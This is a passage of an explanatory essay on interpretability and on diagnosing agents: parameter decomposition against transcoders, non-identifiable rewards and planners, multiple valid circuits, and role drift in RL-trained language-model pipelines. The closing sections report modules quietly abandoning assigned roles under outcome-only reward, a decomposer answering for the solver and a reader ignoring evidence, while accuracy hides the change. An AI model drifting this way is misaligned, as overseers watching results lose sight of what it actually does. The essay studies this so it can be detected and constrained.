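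One of the six heads in this model's second layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a "previous-token head". But Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. These are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had paid strong attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no discernible effect.

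The same head also helps direct attention to the last boundary in the text. For this, the same query subcomponent interacts with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This computation also seems to span most of the heads, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from calculating how strongly the two subcomponents interact, not from removing them. If this account is right, an engineer who removed the "previous-token head" would damage part of both computations and leave much of each in place.

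Another example shows why it helps to define importance by ablation. One query subcomponent activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs, but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". A query affects attention only when a key matches it, and these words supply that key. An investigator who looked only at the subcomponent's activations would think it played a role in sentences where removing it makes no difference.

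Braun and colleagues hoped to find mechanisms that span layers, like the one for the blue sky. A rank-one subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. One group handles opening angle brackets and has members in the value matrices of two layers. The researchers seldom used these groups, though, because they could usually interpret individual subcomponents without them.

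### The comparison with transcoders

The main rival method replaces a network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with transcoders. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it replaces but activates only a few at a time, so each unit is easier to interpret. Cross-layer transcoders also write to later layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues first trained transcoders in the usual way, to imitate the activity of each layer. Parameter decomposition gave better predictions than these transcoders for the same number of active parts. But the comparison favoured parameter decomposition, because it trains on the model's final output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output as well, the advantage disappeared.

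What remained was a difference in reliability. After replacing all the feed-forward layers, a researcher can give each substitute either the activity that the original model would have produced or the activity that the earlier substitutes actually produce, errors included. A substitute that does the same computation as the original layer should do about equally well either way. The table shows how much the prediction error rose:

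| Method | Tested under training conditions | Tested under different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activity | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | about 0.13 to 0.19 | about 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

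The first three rows show transcoders that each replace one layer. The best of them beat parameter decomposition under the conditions they were trained for, but did much worse under others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors as well as imitate the layers. Parameter decomposition has less opportunity to do this because every selection of subcomponents is still a set of weights for the original architecture.

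Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones when they have more units. In a small transcoder, 57% of the units had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for parameter decomposition at the same size ratio. In parameter decomposition, the number of subcomponents that activated at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, however many were available.

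Transcoders, which imitate layers, do better on consistency between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the most similar pairs of transcoder units had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 is identical. The figure for whole subcomponents was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained ones but still low. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

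### Why the princess lost her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues traced why the model, given the text "The princess lost", predicted "her" next with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, once with adversarial ablations and once without.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents kept |
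|---|---|---|
| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random ablation | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial ablation | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

In an appealing interpretation of the set of six, four subcomponents carry the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The set also works if "lady" replaces "princess". In the full model, removing the subcomponent that delivers the gender information changes the top prediction to "his", which confirms that this pathway matters.

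But the six subcomponents explain only part of the prediction. They raise the probability of "her" above the original 0.586, which suggests that the set omits subcomponents that support other predictions. Adversarial ablation of the rest almost eliminates "her", so some subcomponents outside the set can strongly affect the result. The set of 150 is more faithful but still incomplete, and nobody has interpreted all of it.

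The easier test was also misleading in a second case. The model normally predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". When the researchers removed the second attention layer's outputs at the last position, the probability fell to 0.015. When they did the same in the selected circuit, with everything outside it removed, the probability stayed at about 1. An investigator who relied on the easier test would have concluded that the layer contributed nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects many published circuits, because researchers usually find them without adversarial ablations.

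Even the subcomponents can have several roles. One of the four that carry the gender information responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, particularly scientific ones. The diagrams that link the subcomponents also don't fully describe the computation. They show the strength of each influence for a single text, estimated from gradients, which isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

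### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has a known job, an engineer should be able to change that job without retraining. In the two-job matrix, changing what part B writes from (0, 1) to (0, 3) would turn the response to (1, −1) into (0, 6) and leave the response to (1, 1) unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. Six subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. In one of them, they replaced the vector it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A rule that always put "o" after a colon would not have worked, because colons have many other uses.

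Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The manual edit therefore has an advantage mainly when there are few examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they chose a task with unusually specialised subcomponents.

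A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by fine-tuning chosen subcomponents of the same model. Its author reports that performance improved immediately after the switch to the single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The evidence is informal, but it suggests that the descriptions can help engineers choose which weights to train.

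### Size, cost and agents

In a post reproduced by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but they have not yet shown this. Ward and colleagues used gradient routing on a model with 32 billion parameters, almost 500 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided.

The amount of computation required may be a serious obstacle. The helper network that predicts causal importance has eight layers, each much wider than those of the model under study. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model has. Training ran for 400,000 steps, and each step included several runs of the model to find damaging ablations. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by recovering only the mechanisms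 that a network uses on a chosen set of inputs. This could suit an engineer who wants to explain one kind of failure without mapping the whole network.

Published applications appear to cover only toy networks and language models, not agents. Bushnaq and colleagues name vision models, models that combine several kinds of data, and biological models as the next candidates. In principle the method works on any architecture. The Sokoban agent would be a good test because Taufeeque and colleagues have already described many of its mechanisms using other methods.

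The method may be harder to apply to agents, regardless of their size, because it assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. This is plausible for a language model, which does not need its knowledge of German for most English sentences. But an agent may predict, value and choose at every step. Suppose the inputs to the two-job matrix always mixed (1, 1) and (1, −1) in varying proportions. Both parts would then matter on every input, and ablations could not separate the two jobs. Splitting the matrix by its columns, with one part for each input neuron, would also require two parts per input, so the training penalties would not favour parts A and B over this split.

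An engineer might get around this by choosing inputs on which only one role matters, such as situations where every action earns the same reward but leads to a different place. That would help only if the agent's weights compute the roles separately. If a path channel in the Sokoban agent uses one number as both a forecast and a value, the weights that produce it serve both roles on every board, and dividing those weights more finely would not separate the roles.

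## The case that no division is uniquely correct

Methods for building, training or finding parts all assume that enough evidence would show which part caused a behaviour. Some researchers argue that several divisions of an agent can fit the same evidence equally well. If so, the division is not identifiable, which in statistics means that the evidence does not determine it uniquely.

The main results of this kind differ in how much the investigator knows. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation but cannot look inside it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lets the observer inspect the agent's world model and decision rule, but the observer cannot try any action that the agent avoids. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux,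 Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the investigator complete access to a small network, including the ability to intervene on it.

### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann want to infer what people value from how they act, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

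Suppose a robot always turns left at a fork. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Turns left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

The same construction works for every policy. Let R_π be 1 for the action that π chooses in each situation and 0 for all others. A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces π exactly.

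To get the reward-minimising version, define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both signs in any pair that fits gives another pair that fits, with the opposite values. This is true even of a pair that describes the agent's real values and real biases.

The indifferent planner in the last row has the policy built in and ignores its input, so it is compatible with every reward function, and the agent's behaviour can't rule any of them out. A planner has an output for every possible reward function, but the observer sees its output for only one. Watching the robot at more forks reveals more of its policy, but not what the planner would output for a different reward function.

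Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best action nor the order of the agent's preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain however many environments the observer sees, because the agent may not be optimal. Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from behaviour because they assumed that the agent was competent, which is an assumption about its planner.

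The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Regret is the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. If the worst possible regret is 10, the behaviour of a person alone can never rule out a regret of at least 5 for a machine serving that person.

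### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which a single symbol represents the true pair. They therefore consider only languages that need little code for basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. Let c be the most these operations can add to a program's length.

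Any pair that fits already contains a way to produce the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. Adding a short instruction to follow that policy whatever the reward gives the indifferent pair. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This includes the simplest pair, so the indifferent pair and the pair that uses R_π are both within c of the shortest possible length. Reversing both signs also changes the length by at most c, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent's values from their opposites.

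Even a small difference in length can be decisive, because a common form of Occam's razor halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit in its program. Ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest of all, applying the rule strictly would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that a pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. They call this a conjecture and support it only informally.

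Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a reasonable pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people would have to include such details. The indifferent pair needs no such details, because every reward is zero and so no choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so the policy alone does not seem to determine those judgements.

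These arguments do not establish the conjecture, because an account that contains more information need not require a longer program. A program that lists prime numbers endlessly contains more information than a table of the first million primes, yet it is far shorter. Similarly, a planner with realistic biases and a realistic reward function might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer, because it would need that program plus an extra instruction.

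It is hard to say whether this is true of people, and there is less reason to expect it of trained networks. Agent 3 in the gambling example stores only a score, so the shortest program for its behaviour probably contains neither a prediction nor a value.

### What assumptions and interventions add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and cannot derive these from behaviour. They point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

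A common assumption is noisy rationality, in which an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^value. If the robot turned left three times as often as right, then under this assumption the value of left exceeds that of right by ln 3, or about 1.1. If we assumed instead that the robot was noisily irrational and favoured low values, the same record would put right ahead by 1.1. The assumption therefore determines which option we infer the robot prefers. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will also misinterpret the agent's systematic mistakes as preferences.

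Unlike an outside observer, the engineer of an artificial agent can sometimes change the agent's internal reward signal and rerun the planner. If the engineer changes the robot's stored reward for left from 1 to −1, a robot that seeks high rewards turns right. If it still turns left, its policy does not depend on that signal. The result rules out either the reward-seeking planner or the indifferent one.

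An engineer can describe the same internal signal as a reward that the planner seeks or, with the signs of both planner and reward reversed, as a penalty that it avoids. Changing the signal can't show which description is right, because both predict the same result for every change. To choose between them, the engineer needs to link the signal to something outside the planner. Dreamer has such a link, because its reward predictor learned to match the reward that its trainers supplied. Without one, the two descriptions are different labels for the same mechanism, but the choice of label still matters to anyone who wants to give the agent more of what it values.

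The devaluation experiments with people and mice also needed both an intervention and the assumption that someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate pudding wants chocolate milk less.

### Dividing a loss between the decision rule and the world model

Zhu and colleagues show that even an agent with separate modules for prediction and choice has these problems if the only evidence is a record of what it did.

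They consider an agent with a learned world model and a fixed decision rule that uses the model to choose a policy. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π in the real world, and J* the best return possible. Let π̂ be the policy that the rule chooses with the learned model, and π° the policy the same rule would choose if it had a perfect model. The total loss, J* − J(π̂), is the sum of two parts:

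A = J* − J(π°), the loss due to the decision rule,

W = J(π°) − J(π̂), the loss due to the world model.

A is the loss the agent would still have with a perfect model, and W is how much it would gain by switching to one. A is never negative, but W can be, because a wrong model sometimes happens to lead a poor rule to a good action.

Their proof uses a world that lasts two steps. For example, a robot might choose one of three corridors and then earn a reward of 1 if it has reached a charging station and 0 otherwise. Corridor 0 never leads to the station, corridor 2 always does, and corridor 1 does with probability 1 − λ, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the observer does not know.

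The robot's world model predicts that no corridor leads to the station. Its decision rule compares only corridors 0 and 1, and takes corridor 0 if they look equally good. The robot therefore always takes corridor 0 and earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 by taking corridor 2. Its total loss is 1 whatever λ is, but the two parts of the loss depend on λ:

| Chance that corridor 1 leads to the station | Return with the learned model | Return with a perfect model | A | W |
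|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (λ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 (λ = 0.3) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 (λ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a perfect model would lead the robot to take corridor 1 and succeed every time, so the world model accounts for the whole loss. In the bottom row, a perfect model would not help, because the rule excludes the one corridor that works. In every row the robot takes corridor 0 and earns nothing, so the record of its behaviour is the same.

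No analysis of that record can estimate A accurately in all these worlds. Let Â be any estimate of A based on the record, the world model and the decision rule. Since the evidence is the same in every world, so is the distribution of Â. When A = 0 the error is |Â|, and when A = 1 it is |Â − 1|. These errors add up to at least 1, so the expected error must be at least ½ in one of the two worlds. Always guessing ½ achieves this limit. An observer who only has to decide whether A is 0 or 1 cannot guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

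Recording more episodes does not help, even infinitely many. Checking the world model against the record does not help either, because its predictions about corridor 0 are perfectly accurate and any errors concern corridors that the robot never enters. The model might be responsible for the entire loss even though this check would find no fault.

The result does not depend on the rule comparing exact predictions. Zhu and colleagues also consider a rule that imagines N attempts at each of corridors 0 and 1 and takes the one with the better average. With a perfect model and a chance p of success in corridor 1, at least one imagined attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the robot's average return is

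p × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

For p = 0.5 and N = 2, this is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so W = 0.375 and A = 0.625. The decision rule now accounts for more of the loss because it sometimes misses a good corridor when its imagined attempts fail by chance. With the learned model, every imagined attempt fails, so the observer learns nothing even from a full record of those attempts.

### What trials of the avoided action reveal

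The observer could find the answer by sending the robot down corridor 1. If 70 out of 100 trials succeed, λ is about 0.3, so A is about 0.3 and W is about 0.7, with a standard error of roughly 0.05. One trial is generally not enough, because a single success is compatible with any chance of success above zero.

In other settings, the observer needs to run two policies: the one the rule would choose with a perfect model, and one known to be nearly optimal. Zhu and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough. For a two-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step, their formula implies that running each policy for about 3,830 episodes is enough to estimate W to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimate of A has the same margin of error, plus however much the nearly optimal policy falls short of the optimum. The formula is cautious, so far fewer episodes may be enough in practice.

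They also tested the idea on 400 pairs of simulated worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. The two worlds in each pair had the same learned model and record but differed in the effects of one untried action. Without targeted trials, attributions were correct 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. With the largest number of trials, they were always correct, and the average error in the estimated effect of the world model fell from 0.090 to 0.019. Because the pairs were built to be indistinguishable from the record, this result confirms the theory but does not show how often real failures are so ambiguous.

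Even with complete knowledge of all three corridors, the attribution of the loss depends on how A and W are defined. Take the world where corridor 1 never works. Correcting only the world model gains nothing, because the rule ignores corridor 2. Extending only the rule to all three corridors also gains nothing, because the old model predicts that all three fail and the robot still takes corridor 0. Correcting both raises the return to 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the decision rule because their definition corrects the world model first. If the definition corrected the rule first, it would attribute the whole loss to the world model.

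Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their split is relative to one fixed decision procedure. They also show that W does not measure how inaccurate the model is. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the model's only error is to predict 0.01 for the first. The agent follows a strange rule under which it takes the second action if the first has a positive predicted reward, and the third action otherwise. It earns 0 with the learned model and 1 with a perfect one, so W is 1 although the model is wrong by only 0.01. For engineers, W is best understood as how much this agent would gain from a perfect model if nothing else changed.

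### Many circuits and algorithms in one network

Méloux and colleagues avoided the limits on access by studying networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two strategies that researchers use to explain larger networks.

The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network in isolation and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each neuron's activity could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits, with about 536 interpretations each on average and 45,543 in total.

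The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. One algorithm for XOR calculates "A or B" and "not both A and B", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. To test whether certain neurons represent "A or B", the researchers record their activity for one input and insert it while the network processes another. Suppose they take the activity from the input (1, 0) and insert it during a run on (0, 0). In the algorithm, "A or B" changes from false to true and "not both A and B" stays true, so the output should change from 0 to 1. A mapping from steps to neurons passes only if the network matches the algorithm for every pair of inputs. The researchers tried two algorithms on the network, and both had mappings that passed. Leaving out redundant versions, they found 159 such mappings.

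Another XOR network yielded 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Four of 56 logical formulas for XOR had at least one perfect mapping.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the explanations hardly differ. Two of the four formulas use the same neurons with opposite labels, so a neuron that stands for "not both" in one stands for "both" in the other. In some of the circuit interpretations, a neuron receives one signal for "not both" and another for "neither". If neither input is 1, then not both are, so "neither" can't be true while "not both" is false. Yet the researchers count two labels for the receiving neuron that differ only in this impossible case. Some of the alternatives do differ in substance. In the second network, for example, either of two neurons could represent "A or B", and a researcher who wanted to edit that step would have to choose between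 them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. The figures for the first strategy are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

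Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once from the same inputs, and the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four. An agent that uses one network for several roles may therefore have fewer rival explanations than these toy results suggest, although nobody has counted them in an agent.

The evidence from larger networks is less complete. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were as small as the ones in the XOR networks, so the test shows mainly that realistic data does not remove the ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

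### Stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues considered whether stricter criteria could leave only one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not do so in their experiments, and they doubt that an extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They think causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a detailed one, is more promising. It would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving anything out.

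The adversarial test that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to language models is a step in this direction. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit work in isolation. The adversarial test would also reject a circuit that works in isolation but fails when some of the omitted neurons are active.

Even this test can fail to single out one circuit when a network is redundant. Suppose a network computes the same answer twice and outputs 1 if the two copies add up to at least 1. If the correct answer is 1, either copy alone is enough, however much of the other we remove. If the correct answer is 0, both copies are 0, and removing either changes nothing. Each copy therefore passes the test. The network has two minimal circuits because it computes the answer twice, so a researcher who reports that either copy is sufficient has described it correctly.

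Another suggestion is to combine several criteria. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers explain a network at several levels and test each explanation in different ways. An explanation that passed these tests would be more trustworthy, but there is no proof that only one would pass.

### Explanations that are useful without being unique

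Perhaps an explanation of a network does not need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to suggest that more than one explanation of a network may also remain consistent with the evidence. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

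This view bears on a dispute about one method for locating algorithms in networks. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, producing an explanation that misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted and controlled behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

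For an engineer who has to repair an agent, rival explanations are harmless if they predict the same result for every repair under consideration. The two XOR formulas with opposite labels meet this standard because they lead to the same edits. The rival accounts of the robot in the corridors don't meet it, because a better world model would fix the robot if corridor 1 works but would achieve nothing if it doesn't. Both accounts fit the robot's record perfectly, so it is not enough for an explanation to predict what the agent has done so far.

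Researchers disagree about whether rival circuits in language models meet the standard. If the circuits all have the same function, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports, the choice between them may matter little for predictions. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. When circuits differ in this way, two competent analysts could make different but defensible choices and give an auditor conflicting explanations of the same model.

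Zhu and colleagues avoid assigning blame altogether. They ask whether a particular change of behaviour that the world model recommends is safe to adopt. Let S be the estimated gain according to the model, B a limit on how far the model's errors could distort that gain, and ξ a limit on the error from using a finite number of simulations. The agent adopts the change only if

S − B − ξ > 0.

If the estimated gain is 0.30 and the limits are 0.15 and 0.05, the margin is 0.10 and the agent goes ahead. If B is 0.30, the agent keeps its old behaviour until there is more evidence. In the simulated worlds, accepting every change that looked beneficial did harm in 5.10% of cases, and applying the rule reduced this to 0.30%.

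The rule still depends on evidence about actions that the agent might not otherwise take, and small gains take many trials to verify. Suppose an old action succeeds half the time and a new one has a success rate that is either 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower. According to Zhu and colleagues' lower limit, an engineer who accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction needs at least 17 trials to tell which. For a difference of 0.01, the minimum is 1,657.

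## Whether modules keep their assigned roles during training

The case for separate modules depends on each module performing the role it is named for. A module may not do so after training, because designers choose the names beforehand and training often rewards only the final result. For example, another module may take over the planning during training, so that replacing the planner with a better one doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An engineer who sees no change may then wrongly conclude that planning was not the problem.

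### Why rewarding the result leaves the division of labour open

In a system that counts the black dogs in a photo, a "find" module should mark every dog, a "filter" module should keep the black ones, and a "count" module should count what remains. If the photo shows three dogs and two are black, "find" should pass on three and "filter" two. But "find" could mark only the two black dogs, and "filter" could pass on whatever it receives. The answer is 2 either way, so a reward for the right answer does not favour the intended division.

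In practice, modules do not always keep their assigned roles. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied a system that combines modules to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. They gave it the correct sequence of modules for each sentence, and experts marked what each module should pick out in 536 examples. The version with the most flexible counting module judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, almost as many as an undivided network (71.7%). But its modules' outputs matched the experts' marks with an average F1 score of only 0.11, when the best possible score was 0.89.

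The flexible counting module received image features as well as the other modules' marks, so it could do their work. When the researchers replaced it with one that only added up the marks, the F1 score rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 68.4%. Their most faithful version scored 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%. It had a restricted counting module, and the researchers had first trained "find" and "filter" on examples with known outputs. They also let each module see only the words it was supposed to use. Otherwise, the network's representation of "car" in "red car" may also contain "red", and "find" can do the filtering.

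### Role drift in two language-model pipelines

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) studied how modules' roles change during reinforcement learning. They call it "role drift" when a module departs from its assigned role while the whole system's accuracy holds steady or improves. They trained two pipelines of Qwen2.5 language models with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

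The retrieval pipeline answers yes/no questions. A query generator turns the question into a search, a fixed retriever finds Wikipedia passages by matching words, and a reader answers. The query generator and the reader are separate models with 3 billion parameters each. The reader's role is to answer from the passages instead of from facts it memorised in earlier training.

The other pipeline answers questions that take several steps. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters receives the question and some passages and writes simpler sub-questions, which a solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers in order. If the question is "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is?", the decomposer should write a sub-question about which country that is, followed by "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the first answer. It should not write "Nepal", because the solver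 is supposed to find the country.

Cao and colleagues tested the reader by changing the passages to support the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows the evidence should answer no. Over ten rounds of training, the share of answers that followed the altered evidence fell gradually from 0.86 to 0.54. A reader that ignored the passages would score 0.506 by chance.

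The decomposer increasingly wrote sub-questions that contained answers it should have left to the solver. The share of such sub-questions rose from 0.14 to 0.60, with an abrupt jump after the fourth round. Final accuracy improved in both pipelines, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would have missed this change.

Cao and colleagues attribute each change to the weakness of another module. The retriever sometimes supplies a wrong passage, so the reader can often do better by answering from memory. The small solver often cannot answer an abstract sub-question, but it can copy an answer that the decomposer has written into the sub-question. They deliberately chose a weak solver, partly to increase the pressure to drift.

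The probes show that the modules' behaviour changed, but they do not fully show what the new behaviour was. A reader that ignored the passages and always recalled the true answer from memory would score 0 on the altered questions, not 0.5. A score of 0.54 could therefore come from a mixture of evidence and memory, or partly from guessing. Given an unrelated passage, the reader still answered correctly 18.7% of the time, which suggests some use of memory. But guessing yes or no every time would give about 50%, so the reader apparently often gave neither answer.

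The decomposer measure also counts answers to intermediate steps. In one example, the decomposer did part of the solver's job by naming Pecos County, the answer to the first step, but the solver still had to find which county borders it.

### How Role Anchor works

To limit drift, Cao and colleagues add a training penalty called Role Anchor. It uses the effect of a module's role prompt as a stand-in for the role itself. For each module they write a role prompt s_r and a neutral prompt s_0 that omits some of the role's instructions. The role utility of a possible next token v after the text h is

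u(h, v) = log p(v | h, s_r) − log p(v | h, s_0).

It is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and can continue with "#1" or "Nepal". The role prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the neutral prompt gives each 0.5. The role utilities are ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. Subtracting their average leaves 0.69 and −0.69, which measure how strongly the role prompt favours "#1" over "Nepal".

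Let ū be a role utility after this subtraction, and ū_ref the same quantity in a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the average over positions in the text of

(1/|C|) Σ (ū − ū_ref)²,

where C contains the five tokens the current model considers most likely. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, added up over the modules. If the decomposer comes to write "#1" with a probability of 0.2 under either prompt, the role prompt no longer has any effect. Both utilities are then 0, and the penalty at that position is 0.69² ≈ 0.48.

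Subtracting the average lets a module improve in ways unrelated to its role. But a zero penalty guarantees only that the role prompt has kept its relative effect, so the module may no longer perform the role. In the original model, the role prompt multiplies the odds of "#1" by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If training lowers the probability of "#1" under the neutral prompt to 0.1, the same effect raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. The decomposer then writes "Nepal" with a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69, instead of 0.2, and the penalty is still zero.

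In the experiments, however, the penalty did keep both modules close to their original behaviour:

| Pipeline | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Final accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval | Answers that follow altered evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Decomposition | Final accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
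| Decomposition | Sub-questions that contain an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

Cao and colleagues report three different values for how often the reader followed altered evidence without the anchor. Their table gives 0.589, an average over three training runs at a fixed point near the end, while their text gives 0.54 and a separate comparison of penalty strengths gives 0.75. All three are below the starting value of 0.86, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

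### What the lost accuracy measures

Role Anchor lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in the retrieval pipeline and by 25.3 in the decomposition pipeline. Reinforcement learning alone improved the decomposition pipeline by 31.0 points, compared with only 5.7 with the anchor. On average across the three runs, the anchor removed 86% of the gain, with a spread of 19 percentage points. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the decomposer doing the solver's job.

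This conclusion assumes that the penalty only stopped modules from violating their roles and did not affect other learning. The comparison of penalty strengths gives some reason to doubt this. In the decomposition pipeline, accuracy was lower at medium strengths than at the highest one, although the medium strengths allowed more answers in the sub-questions. If accuracy fell only because the penalty prevented those answers, a stronger penalty should have lowered it more.

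The highest strength also gave an accuracy of 0.35 in that comparison, against 0.297 in the main results. If 0.35 replaces 0.297 and the other figures stay the same, about 65% of the gain would disappear instead of 86%. Most of the gain still plausibly depended on drift, but the exact share is much less certain.

The researchers also compared the direction of the decomposer's weight updates with a "drift direction". The average alignment, where 1 would mean the same direction, was 0.50 without the anchor and −0.06 with it. They take this as evidence that the penalty redirects learning instead of suppressing it. But they calculated the drift direction from the unanchored runs, so some of the alignment in those runs is built in. Successive updates with the anchor also pointed in almost unrelated directions, as they might if the decomposer was learning very little.

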